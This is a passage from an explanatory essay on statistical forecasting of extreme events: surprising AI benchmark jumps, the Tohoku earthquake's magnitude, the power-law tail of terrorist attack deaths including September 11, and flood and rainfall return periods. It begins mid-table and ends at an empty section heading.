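| Hypothesis | Expected score above old line | Miss | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 0 | 7 | 0.0022 |
| Level shift | 6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Slope change | 12 | 5 | 0.044 |

The score is about 20 times as probable under a level shift as under a slope change, and about 400 times as probable under a level shift as under an outlier. If the forecaster gave an outlier a probability of 60%, a level shift 25% and a slope change 15% after the first score, the probability of a level shift is now about 97%, and that of an outlier is below 1%. Some other scores would have been less informative, since a score of 3 is equally probable under an outlier and a level shift, and a score of 9 is equally probable under a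 level shift and a slope change.

These ratios assume thin-tailed noise in the second score, which is odd after allowing for a freak error in the first. If the noise follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2, the ratio favoring a level shift over a slope change falls from 20 to about 8, and the ratio favoring it over an outlier from 400 to about 22. A level shift is still the best explanation, but a forecaster who initially strongly favored an outlier would have reason to wait for a third score.

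The estimated size of the noise matters just as much, and Chen and Liu warn that outliers inflate it. If nine earlier releases scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 2, including the 6-point jump as a tenth raises the estimate to about 2.7 and lowers the two ratios to about 5 and 28. Chen and Liu suggest leaving the suspect value out of the calculation, trimming the largest deviations, or using the median deviation, which one extreme value barely changes.

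They also describe a pattern that the example leaves out, the temporary change, in which a disturbance's effect fades. They recommend assuming that 70% of the effect remains from one period to the next. If a period is half a year, a 6-point jump would shrink to 4.2 points by the time of the second model, and a score of 7 would favor a permanent level shift over a temporary change by only 2.4 to 1. Two more half-yearly scores of exactly 6 would bring the odds to about 50 to 1. A jump that came from an unusually expensive model might fade like this as other developers' budgets catch up.

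Waiting also makes it easier to tell a level shift from a slope change. Three months after the jump, the two forecasts are only 3 points apart, and a score exactly on the level-shift forecast favors a level shift by about 3 to 1. After six months, the forecasts are 6 points apart, and a score exactly on the level-shift forecast favors a level shift by 90 to 1. The logarithm of this ratio grows with the square of the time since the jump, so it quadruples when the wait doubles.

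All this assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If both models took the same flawed test, the same error could inflate both scores, which would look exactly like a level shift. Retesting the first model on different tasks guards against this, and it doesn't require waiting for another release.

Forecasters often have to act before the later scores arrive. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting time series with outliers*, found that an outlier near the end of a series can substantially distort the next forecast, and that statistical procedures may lack the information to identify its type. They see this as a reason to combine statistical forecasts with judgment. For AI, that judgment could rest on what the developer changed. A level shift is more plausible if there is a new training method that others can copy, and an outlier if there is a scoring error.

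### The cost of choosing a breakpoint afterwards

The worked example set the slope change to start half a year before the jump. An analyst who chose the start and the new rate after seeing both scores could make a slope change fit perfectly. If progress sped up by 2 points a year starting three years before the jump, models should be 6 points above the old line at the jump and 7 points above it half a year later. Those are exactly the observed scores, so this slope change fits better than the level shift.

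Scores from before the jump could be evidence against a change in trend, but when scores are noisy and the change could have happened on many dates, an analyst can often find a convincing breakpoint by chance.

The risk of a false alarm is easiest to calculate for one-off outliers. Suppose 40 models follow an unchanged trend with normal noise. A model picked in advance has a 4.6% chance of landing more than two standard deviations from the line, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does so is about 84%. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the analyst has to raise the threshold to about 3.2 standard deviations. Chen and Liu's procedure takes this approach by calculating a test statistic for every date and type of disturbance, then comparing the largest with a critical value the analyst set beforehand.

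Searching for a change in slope is somewhat less prone to false alarms than running 40 independent tests, because moving the breakpoint by one release leaves most of the data on the same side and so gives a similar result. The search still needs a penalty for trying many breakpoints.

Many change-point programs add a fixed penalty for each break and accept a break only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. One common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, requires each extra parameter to make the data at least √n times as probable, where n is the number of observations. A slope change at an unknown date adds two parameters, the date and the new rate. With 40 models, the data would have to be more than 40 times as probable under the line with the slope change as under the unbroken line.

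A Bayesian analyst who spreads the prior over the possible dates doesn't need a separate penalty. Suppose there are 20 equally plausible breakpoints. At the best one, the data favor a slope change by 60 to 1, and at the other 19 a slope change fits so badly that its likelihood is practically zero. The likelihood ratio for a slope change at *some* date is the average over all 20, which is only 3 to 1. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability of a slope change should move to 25%. Treating the best date as the only candidate would give 87%.

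The new slope is also hard to estimate when the breakpoint is close to the end of the series, because few scores determine it. With noise of 2 points, a slope based on two scores half a year apart has a standard error of about 5.7 points a year. On a trend that rises 15 points a year, noise alone could easily make progress seem to have sped up by a third. Anthropic's slope comparison for the AECI is subject to the same error when its breakpoint is recent. More scores after the break reduce this error, and scores that arrive after the analyst has fixed the breakpoint need no correction for the search that chose it.

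## What did the 2011 Tohoku earthquake teach about the largest possible event?

Seismologists may wait centuries for another earthquake as large as the last record, so they have to draw conclusions from one event. AI forecasters can check a surprising score against the next release, often within months.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 struck off Tohoku, the northeastern part of Japan's main island. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. The tsunami overtopped ten-meter seawalls and crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan's official hazard map had put the largest earthquake for the area at about magnitude 7.7, which releases roughly a hundredth as much energy.

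### Why the Gutenberg–Richter law needs an upper limit

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get bigger:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is close to 1. With b = 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Magnitudes therefore have a thin, exponential tail.

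Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the seismic moment M, which is the rigidity of the rock times the area of fault that moves times the distance it slips. With M in newton-meters and m as the magnitude, log₁₀ M = 1.5m + 9.1, so each unit of magnitude multiplies the moment, and roughly the energy, by 10^1.5, or about 32. Substituting this into the Gutenberg-Richter law gives a power law for the moment with tail exponent α = b/1.5, or about 2/3 since b is about 1.

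Since α is below 1, the power law has an infinite mean. Earthquakes between magnitude 8 and 9 are ten times rarer than those between 7 and 8 but release about 32 times as much energy on average, so as a group they release about three times as much. This growth cannot continue forever, because the slow movement of the plates supplies only limited energy. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, conclude that the tail must eventually fall faster than the power law.

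Some seismologists cut the law off at a maximum magnitude. Others taper it, multiplying it by about e^(−M/M_c), where M is the seismic moment. At the corner magnitude, which corresponds to M_c, earthquakes are 37% as frequent as the unmodified law predicts. Half a unit above the corner, they are less than 1% as frequent.

The bend is harder to find in the data. In *The largest earthquakes recorded for over a century...*, González, Corral and Serra (2026) report it above about magnitude 7.6, but Taroni (2025) found no departure from the simple law.

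### What seismologists expected before 2011

Many hazard estimates used the largest earthquake in a region's own record as a guide to the largest possible one. A popular model divided each fault into segments and assumed that an earthquake could not extend beyond its segment.

A theory from 1980 seemed to justify low limits on earthquake size in some places. Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes in different subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where the sinking plate was younger than 80 million years and moved faster than 50 millimeters a year. This pattern made physical sense. Young plates are warm and buoyant, and fast ones increase friction, so youth and speed should both press the plates together more strongly.

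On December 26, 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the maximum under the theory was about magnitude 8. Seth Stein and Emile Okal then rechecked the pattern using satellite measurements of plate speeds and evidence of older earthquakes, such as one in 1700 off the Pacific Northwest. By 2007 they had found that the correlation disappeared. The Tohoku earthquake was another counterexample four years later.

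In *The Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake Need Not Have Been a Surprise*, Stein and Okal (2011) attribute the old pattern to a short record. Magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide, and seismometers date only from the 1880s. At Sumatra, plate motion implies that such earthquakes come about 500 years apart. Most earthquakes rupture one segment of a fault, but occasionally several segments rupture together, and a short record is likely to miss those events. Ruff and Kanamori's explanation was plausible, but the pattern it explained largely reflected which zones happened to have had a giant earthquake recently.

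There was also local evidence of the danger. A large tsunami had struck the Tohoku coast in 869, and satellite positioning showed strain building up on the fault. But most studies assumed that the shallow part of the fault was not accumulating strain. That part slipped by as much as 60 to 80 meters in 2011. Lay and Kanamori (2011), in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*, think a few more years of seafloor measurements would probably have made the danger clearer. Stein and Okal concede that the revised ideas were too new to have reached disaster planners.

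### How Kagan and Jackson estimated the limit

Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake: a surprise?*, argue that a better method was available. They first address the bias in the local record. Between 1977 and 2010, the Tohoku area had 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more. With the area's b-value of 0.96, even a Gutenberg–Richter law with no upper limit gives a 76% chance that a record of this length contains nothing above magnitude 8.5. The largest earthquake in the record, a magnitude 7.7, is therefore weak evidence about the limit.

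The bias shrinks as records get longer. For 18 subduction zones, Kagan and Jackson compared the largest observed earthquake with a corner magnitude that they calculated from plate motion:

| Catalogue | Average largest magnitude observed | Average corner magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 to mid-1995 | 7.69 | 9.42 |
| 1977 to 2010 | 7.98 | 9.36 |
| 1900 to 1976 | 8.17 | 9.55 |

Fitting a tapered law to one zone's earthquakes may not show how high the corner magnitude could be. For the zone from Japan to Kamchatka, 425 earthquakes gave a precise estimate of α and a best estimate of 8.7 for the corner magnitude. The data ruled out corners below about 8.2 but set no upper bound. Even the lower bound was well above the official 7.7.

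Kagan and Jackson therefore pooled the zones. To avoid drawing boundaries that suited their conclusion, they used a division of the globe that predates the modern catalogue. Neither α nor the corner magnitude differed significantly between zones, so they treated a magnitude 9 earthquake in one zone as evidence that the others could have one. Five zones had already had an earthquake of that size within a period of about 110 years.

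The corner magnitudes came from balancing earthquakes against plate motion. The long-term supply of seismic moment per year is

rigidity × fault length × fault width × plate speed × the share of motion that earthquakes release.

Earthquakes must eventually use up this supply. The catalogue gives the rate of moderate earthquakes and α, which leaves the corner moment M_c as the only unknown. The total that earthquakes release is proportional to M_c^(1−α), so setting that total equal to the supply gives M_c. In the Tohoku area, earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 had released only 18% of the calculated supply. Much larger earthquakes could make up the rest.

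With α = 2/3, M_c is proportional to the cube of the supply, so doubling the estimated fault width multiplies M_c by eight and raises the corner magnitude by 0.6. This sensitivity to the inputs is why the published figures varied so much. In 2000, Kagan and Jackson estimated 8.3 from global earthquake statistics. Kagan's plate-motion estimates for subduction zones, from 1997 and 2002, were 8.5 to 8.7. In 2004, Peter Bird and Kagan arrived at about 9.6 with a wider fault zone and stiffer rock, among other changes.

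The last figure looks best in hindsight, but there was already a reason to prefer it. Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, which would have been practically impossible if the corner magnitude were 8.6. The 2004 parameters also imply 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more per century worldwide. Five occurred in the last hundred years, though Kagan and Jackson call such a close match a coincidence.

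They estimate that magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku recur every 300 to 400 years on average. The 109 earthquakes in 34 years come to 3.2 a year, and by the Gutenberg–Richter law a magnitude 9 is 10^(0.96 × (9 − 5.8)), or about 1,200, times rarer than a magnitude 5.8. This gives a return period of about 370 years. The calculation assumes a corner magnitude well above 9, since a lower one would make the return period longer.

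The historical record fits this estimate only loosely. If no comparable earthquake happened between 869 and 2011, the gap lasted 1,142 years, and a gap that long has a probability of about 4% if events are independent and the return period is 350 years. Kagan and Jackson reply that historians may have underestimated an earthquake in 1611. Other researchers have proposed return periods of 260 to 880 years and of 500 to 1,000 years.

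### Can a catalogue reveal a maximum?

The statisticians Gert Zöller and Matthias Holschneider and their colleagues agree that the size of the earthquake was no surprise, but doubt that anyone can estimate a maximum magnitude from earthquake catalogues. Once an assumed maximum is well above the largest recorded earthquake, raising it further hardly changes the probability of the data. Japan's catalogue, for instance, has 180 earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 9 since the year 684. With b = 0.92, these data are only about 1.4 times as probable if the maximum is 10 as they are if there is no maximum.

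A Bayesian analyst who sets no upper limit on the maximum magnitude never gets a usable posterior distribution. *Estimation of the maximum magnitude...* (Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl, 2011) shows that the analyst has to impose an upper bound, and that the answer depends heavily on the bound chosen. An informative prior doesn't help much, because only an extreme event changes it.

Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, also used the Japanese data to try to distinguish a maximum of 9.5 from no maximum. If the test wrongly rejects a true maximum of 9.5 in 5% of cases, it fails to detect that there is no maximum in 26% of cases. For the safety of critical facilities, they want that second error rate to be about 1 in 10,000. Reaching that rate would take around 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit of the supposed maximum,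 but Japan has recorded 35 between magnitude 8 and 9 in more than 1,300 years. Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing about mmax*, conclude that estimates of the maximum based only on a fault zone's own earthquakes "have to be dismissed."

This criticism applies more to the official figure of 7.7 than to the work of Kagan and Jackson, who also distrust local catalogues and rely on plate motion. It also applies to pooled catalogues, although more data help. Using global data, Corral and Serra can place the corner magnitude only between 8.6 and 10.2. They expect this range to narrow substantially by 2100 if the earthquake rate and α stay constant.

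Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues recommend estimating the largest earthquake expected in a given period rather than the largest possible. In *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan* (2014), they put the chance of a magnitude 9 or greater somewhere in Japan at about 20% in any 30 years. That may be too high, because it implies about one every 134 years and the catalogue has a single magnitude 9 in 1,329 years, though its early centuries are incomplete. Still, the largest earthquake expected in a given period is finite, and planners can use an estimate of it without knowing the absolute maximum.

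### What the earthquake changed

How much the earthquake changed an estimate depended on what the estimate was based on. The local figures below come from Kagan and Jackson (2012), *Long- and short-term earthquake forecasts during the Tohoku sequence*, and the global ones from Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), *Convergence of the frequency-size distribution of global earthquakes*. For the last row, Zöller and colleagues compared data that ended 30 years before Tohoku with data up to 2012.

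| Estimate | Before Tohoku | After Tohoku |
|---|---|---|
| Corner magnitude, from Tohoku earthquakes alone | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Corner magnitude, from Tohoku plate motion | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Corner magnitude, from earthquakes worldwide | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Median for Japan's largest earthquake in 30 years | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The local catalogue misleadingly implied before the earthquake that a magnitude 9 was practically impossible, and after it that magnitudes had almost no upper limit. The estimate based on plate motion did not change, because one earthquake doesn't change the speed of a plate. Kagan and Jackson's long-term forecast of earthquake rates changed by only a few percent, even though their short-term forecast rose several hundredfold with the aftershocks.

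Estimates from pooled earthquake statistics that did not use plate motion were less stable. The worldwide corner magnitude had already risen from 8.0 to 8.6 after Sumatra, and the two earthquakes together raised the corner moment about 32-fold. Just before Sumatra, a standard criterion for choosing between models favored a taper over the simple law by about 55 to 1. After Tohoku, it favored the simple law by about 7 to 1. Bell and colleagues give these figures as 2,981 and 54, but their formula contains a factor of 2 that must be removed when converting to odds. They still doubt that the simple law is right, and suggest that regions have different limits and that many have not yet had an earthquake close to theirs.

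Differences between subduction zones would weaken the case for treating them all alike. Kagan and Jackson found no significant differences, but each zone's corner magnitude was uncertain by about 0.3, so they could have missed moderate ones. Brizzi and colleagues (2018) found that giant earthquakes occur more often than chance would explain in long subduction zones with thick sediment in the trench. Pooling data across zones can correct a local estimate that is far too low and still overstate the danger in some places.

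### Would pooling work for AI laboratories?

For AI, pooling would mean combining the release histories of several companies. A large jump at one company would raise the estimated chance of a jump at the others, and the absence of large jumps in a company's own history would lower its estimate only slightly.

This works only if the companies' gains come from similar distributions, which is hard to check with so few companies. Kagan and Jackson had data on 4,217 earthquakes. With eight large gains at each of five companies, the standard error of α is about 35% for a single company and 16% for all 40 gains combined. Chance could easily produce an estimated α of 1.5 at one company and 2.5 at another, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak grounds for pooling.

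The gains would also have to be reasonably independent. AI companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a new training method may produce gains at several of them at once. If the surprises at five companies have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average provides only as much information as the average from 1.7 independent companies.

Seismologists can analyze earthquakes from 1920 and 2020 together because the process has barely changed. Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, could not distinguish the timing of large earthquakes since 1900 from a constant-rate process, even with the giant earthquakes of 2004 and 2011 included. By contrast, AI companies change their hardware, budgets and methods within a few years. A forecaster could adjust for this by measuring each gain in capability against the trend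 and typical scatter of its own time, but this helps only if the shape of the tail stays the same while the pace of progress changes.

AI also lacks an equivalent of plate motion, which did more than pooling to keep the Tohoku estimate steady. Growth in computing power is perhaps the closest equivalent, since money and chip supply limit it and outsiders can estimate it. But no conservation law links computing power to capability, and a better training method produces more capability from the same computing power.

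Adding more benchmarks would provide little new evidence about the largest possible jump in AI capability. Holschneider and colleagues found that satellite measurements of ground movement add little to an earthquake catalogue from the same years, but geological traces of much older earthquakes can help. Likewise, a second capability index built from the same models would mostly repeat the first. The histories of other technologies provide more independent evidence, if their jumps resemble those in AI.

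## Was the September 11 attack an outlier?

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The RAND-MIPT database of terrorist attacks, which lists each target separately, gives 2,749 deaths for New York. The next deadliest attack in its records up to 2007, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. Seismologists could check the Tohoku earthquake against the speed of the plates, but terrorism has no equivalent, so researchers have to judge whether such a large attack was a fluke mainly from the sizes of the other attacks.

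### A power law for attacks

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) examined 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006. Death tolls above 12 fitted a power law well, with a tail exponent α of about 1.4 (they report the density exponent, about 2.4). With α = 1.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again.

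The total number of deaths and injuries per attack also followed a power law for each type of weapon and in both industrialized and poorer countries, though the exponents differed. By contrast, an existing model that the researchers adapted, which used political and economic conditions to predict the number of attacks, never predicted as many as 10 deaths for a single attack. They concluded that September 11 was not statistically unusual, though it may have been unusual as an operation.

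### How likely was an attack this large?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this pattern to estimate the probability of the New York attack from data on 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They first removed the New York attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate. To decide where the tail begins, they fitted a power law above each possible threshold and kept the threshold with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and actual distributions. This gave a threshold of 10 deaths, with 994 attacks at or above it.

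In a simple version of their calculation, each of those attacks had a chance of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749 people. Among 994 attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.38, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

This version treats α as exact. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap. They drew a new set of attacks at random from the record, with some attacks appearing several times and others not at all, then refitted the tail and recalculated the probability. They averaged the results of 10,000 repetitions. They also tried a lognormal and a stretched exponential distribution because the data could not rule out either one. The tails of both eventually fall faster than any power law.

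| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard would have considered the attack statistically unlikely if its probability had been below about 1%. They also estimated high probabilities in two checks. The estimate was 53% with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly. It was 48% with only attacks from before 1998, most of them international, so an analyst could have seen the danger before 2001.

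For the decade from 2012 to 2021, they put the New York attack back into the data. The main unknown was how many attacks there would be. The yearly number of deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They therefore calculated the chance of another attack with at least 2,749 deaths under three scenarios:

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
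|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of tail model does.

### Objections and replies

In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, one of six identically titled commentaries printed with the paper, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, again without the New York attack. With a threshold of 10 deaths, they put the chance of an attack that large at 9%. The chance fell to 1% with a threshold of 50 and almost to zero with 100, because the estimated shape parameter ξ dropped from 0.56 to −0.03. They doubt that the 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to September 11, and compare this to using ordinary thunderstorms as a guide to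 tropical storms. But only 33 attacks had more than 100 deaths, and the 90% interval for ξ ran from −0.45 to 0.25, so those attacks are consistent with a bounded, thin or heavy tail.

Mohler (2013) found a similar bend in the data for bombings. Fitting a separate power law to bombings with more than 80 deaths cut the estimated chance of one as deadly as September 11 from 37% to about 4%. He also questioned how far the power law extends. With α = 1.4, the largest attack in a record of this length has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people, and it is hard to see how attackers with knives or guns could do that. Schoenberg (2013) suggested using the tapered law that seismologists use for earthquakes, under which September 11 might be an outlier.

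In *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) warn that flexible distributions can overfit when a high threshold leaves few attacks. They give some priority to the power law because it is the only tail model with published mechanisms. In one, which Clauset had earlier proposed with Maxwell Young, more ambitious attacks are less likely to succeed. However, they accept that researchers still disagree about the mechanism and that statisticians have no clear way to compare models with different thresholds. A mechanism that explains attacks with 10 to 500 deaths may not explain one with 3,000, so the published mechanisms are only a modest reason to prefer the power law.

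Other critics objected to treating all attacks since 1968 as independent draws from one distribution. Gill (2013) pointed out that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe had declined dramatically while India had become a major target. Schoenberg expected attacks to cluster, as earthquakes do. White (2013) gave an example of how badly a historical rate can mislead. Assassins killed three of the ten US presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster using that rate in 1902 would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

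Clauset and Woodard replied that their method could incorporate dependence between attacks, and they had already conceded that a stable process is unlikely in the long term. Clustering in time has little effect on the historical estimate. If the sizes of attacks are independent, the chance that at least one is enormous depends on how many attacks there were, not on when they happened. About 8% of deadly attacks killed at least 10 people throughout the surge after 1999, so the sizes also seem to have been more stable than the rate. A changing rate is a greater problem for forecasts, because the number of future attacks is unknown.

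The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data with a known true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained that probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

September 11 is unsurprising under a power law fitted to all attacks with at least 10 deaths, but it looks like an outlier compared with the 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths. The data are not enough to determine which comparison is right.

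### Could a separate process have produced it?

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some extreme events, which he calls "dragon-kings," are too large even for a power law because a mechanism that is weak or absent in smaller events amplified them. When a material under stress breaks, for instance, the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases far more energy than any of them. He also cites stock market crashes. If a 10% fall in one day happens once every four years, three in a row should happen by chance about once in four million years. Crashes that large have happened many times in recent decades, and he attributes them to bursts in which large losses follow one another. The distinction is useful because a separate mechanism may produce warning signs.

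Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, test for dragon-kings by comparing the gap between the largest and second-largest values, on a logarithmic scale, with the gaps further down the list. If α is known, the test is simple, because under a power law the largest event is at least r times the second largest with probability r^(−α). The New York attack killed 5.5 times as many people as the Sinjar bombings. With α = 1.4, the probability of a ratio at least that large is 5.5^(−1.4), or about 9%. Pisarenko and Sornette use a cutoff of 10%, so the attack would just qualify as a dragon-king.

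That result depends on whether a 1994 massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda counts as terrorism. The Global Terrorism Database includes it, which reduces the ratio to 2.3 and, with that database's α of about 1.9, gives a probability of 20%. Outlier tests also depend on the comparison group. Pisarenko and Sornette found no dragon-kings when they compared New York with the other 38 largest US urban areas, but New York, Los Angeles and Chicago all appeared to be dragon-kings when they used only the 14 largest. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, also found such tests highly sensitive to the assumed distribution of the ordinary events.

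With a 10% cutoff, one in ten ordinary power-law samples also produces a false dragon-king. To reduce false alarms to 5%, the largest attack would have to be 8.5 times as deadly as the second-deadliest, or about 4,250 deaths. To reduce them to 1%, the largest attack would have to kill more than 13,000 people.

A stricter cutoff makes real dragon-kings easier to miss. If a separate process lowered the exponent for the ratio from 1.4 to 0.7, making very large gaps much more common, the test would detect it only 22% of the time at the 5% level. Five such events from independent records would raise the detection rate to about 52%, and ten would raise it to about 73%.

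A capability jump caused by AI starting to speed up its own development would be a dragon-king in Sornette's sense, but its size alone would be weak evidence that it had this cause.

### The seven-year forecast

In 2005, Clauset and Young reported the power law in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*. According to Physics World's *Global terrorism follows a power law*, they said that if the pattern and frequency of attacks did not change, the world could expect another attack at least as severe as September 11 within seven years.

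The forecast attack did not happen, as measured by deaths. In 2013, Clauset and Woodard still described September 11 as the largest attack in modern history, and no attack through 2021 killed as many people. But if the average wait is seven years, there is a 37% chance of no such attack in the first seven, so the missed forecast was weak evidence against the estimated rate. The chance of no such attack by the end of 2021, almost 17 years after the announcement, was about 9%. The longer gap is better evidence that the estimated rate was too high, at least for deaths.

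The forecast is hard to score because Clauset and Young defined severity as deaths plus injuries. Their data already listed two attacks with higher totals than September 11, which they recorded as 2,823, counting only the dead. The 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo had 5,012 casualties, and the 1998 embassy bombing in Nairobi had 5,291.

The absence of another such attack does not show that the tail is thin, either. In the status quo scenario for 2012 to 2021, the power law gave a 54% chance of no attack that large and the lognormal gave 81%, so the absence favors the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1. With 10,000 deadly attacks a year, it would have favored the lognormal by about 6 to 1.

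Later attacks have also made September 11 look less isolated. The Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, so September 11 is now at most 2.3 times as deadly as the next deadliest attack. With α = 1.4, the probability of a ratio at least that large is about 31%.

### What happens to the average without the attack

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied 9,101 deadly attacks from a 38.5-year period. The attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each, or about 1,030 people a year in total. Without the New York attack, the yearly total is about 960, only 7% lower.

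The effect is far greater for a single country. Averaged over the same 38.5 years, the New York attack alone accounts for 71 deaths a year in the United States. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, adds about four.

Dropping the attack gives a better idea of an ordinary year, but it understates the risk because it assumes that attacks of this size never happen. The fitted power law implies 0.38 attacks with at least 2,749 deaths every 40 years. These attacks would kill about 9,600 people on average, which is α/(α − 1), or 3.5, times that minimum. That would be 92 deaths a year. The New York attack contributed 69 a year over the 40-year record, so the average with it is closer to the long-run figure than the average without it.

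The figure of 92 depends heavily on attacks much larger than any so far. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the figure would fall to about 37. Under the lognormal model it could be lower still, but at least 8.

Even a complete record can understate the risk, since under the power law about 70% of 40-year records would contain no attack as large as September 11. To describe an ordinary year, an analyst can use the median and give the chance of a very large attack separately.

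## How should the event that prompted a study be counted?

Clauset and Woodard left the New York attack out of their data when they estimated its probability, but included it when they forecast the next decade. Anyone who studies a record because something extreme has just happened has to decide whether to include that event. Including it tends to overstate the risk, because the record ends at an unusually bad moment. Leaving it out tends to understate the risk, because the remaining values were too small to prompt a study.

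Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, derive formulas for the error from including the event that prompted a study and the error from leaving it out. In a simple case, the largest flood of each year follows an exponential distribution, and an analyst waits for a flood above the true 100-year level before estimating the average. The wait lasts 100 years on average but is often much shorter, and in a short record the final flood carries a lot of weight. Including that flood overstates the average by 17% over many such studies, and leaving it out understates the average by about 5%. If the analyst waits only for a flood above the seven-year level, including it overstates the average by 41% and leaving it out understates it by 32%. The size of the 200-year flood is proportional to the average in an exponential distribution, so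 estimates of it are off by the same percentages.

The difference can be much larger when the analyst also has to estimate the shape parameter ξ. In December 2015, the river Lune in northwest England reached 1,740 cubic meters a second, the highest flow recorded on a UK river. Barlow and her co-authors estimated the flood's return period at about 2,560 years using only data from before the flood, and at 188 years when they included it.

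### The Vargas rainfall of 1999

On December 15, 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, note that this was almost three times the previous daily record. The floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people in the state of Vargas.

The standard method at the time was to fit a Gumbel distribution, a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution with ξ fixed at zero, to each year's largest value. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) reports that a Gumbel fit to the years before 1999 implied a return period of about 17 million years.

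Coles and Pericchi reanalyzed the record from before the disaster. They estimated ξ instead of fixing it, averaged over the uncertainty in all the parameters, used daily rainfall instead of yearly maxima, and allowed for two seasons with unknown starting dates. Their model gave about a one in three chance of such a day within 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of about 120 years if the yearly risk is constant.

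A second case in the paper by Sisson and his co-authors shows how much the first two changes matter. In 1998, Hurricane Mitch sent more than twice the previous record volume of water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua. Fits that leave Mitch out give these return periods for that volume:

| Fit | Best-fitting parameters | Averaged over uncertain parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ξ fixed at zero | 824,000 years | 343,000 years |
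| ξ estimated | 916 years | 311 years |

Estimating ξ shortens the return period about 900-fold, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty shortens it by another factor of three.

Including the event also affects the two kinds of model differently. A Gumbel distribution can accommodate the Vargas rainfall only by increasing its scale. If its location stayed the same, the scale would have to be 2.4 times as large to reduce the return period from 17 million years to 1,000, and the distribution would then fit ordinary years badly. With ξ free, the tail can become heavier with less change to the fit for ordinary years. A GEV fit that includes the event gives a return period of about 250 years. The Bayesian model of Coles and Pericchi hardly needed correcting, since it already implied a 27% chance of at least one such day in the 39 years of daily data, compared with about two in a million under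 the Gumbel fit.

Coles and Pericchi fitted their model only to earlier data, but they designed it after the disaster, when they knew what it had to explain. Sisson and his co-authors accept that the assumption of two seasons is open to criticism. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that model alone, since Coles, Pericchi and Sisson reached broadly similar conclusions for rainfall totals over several days in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003). Older records also contained a warning. Belzile and Davison point out in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) that a station near Maiquetía reported 529 mm of rain during floods in February 1951.

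### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

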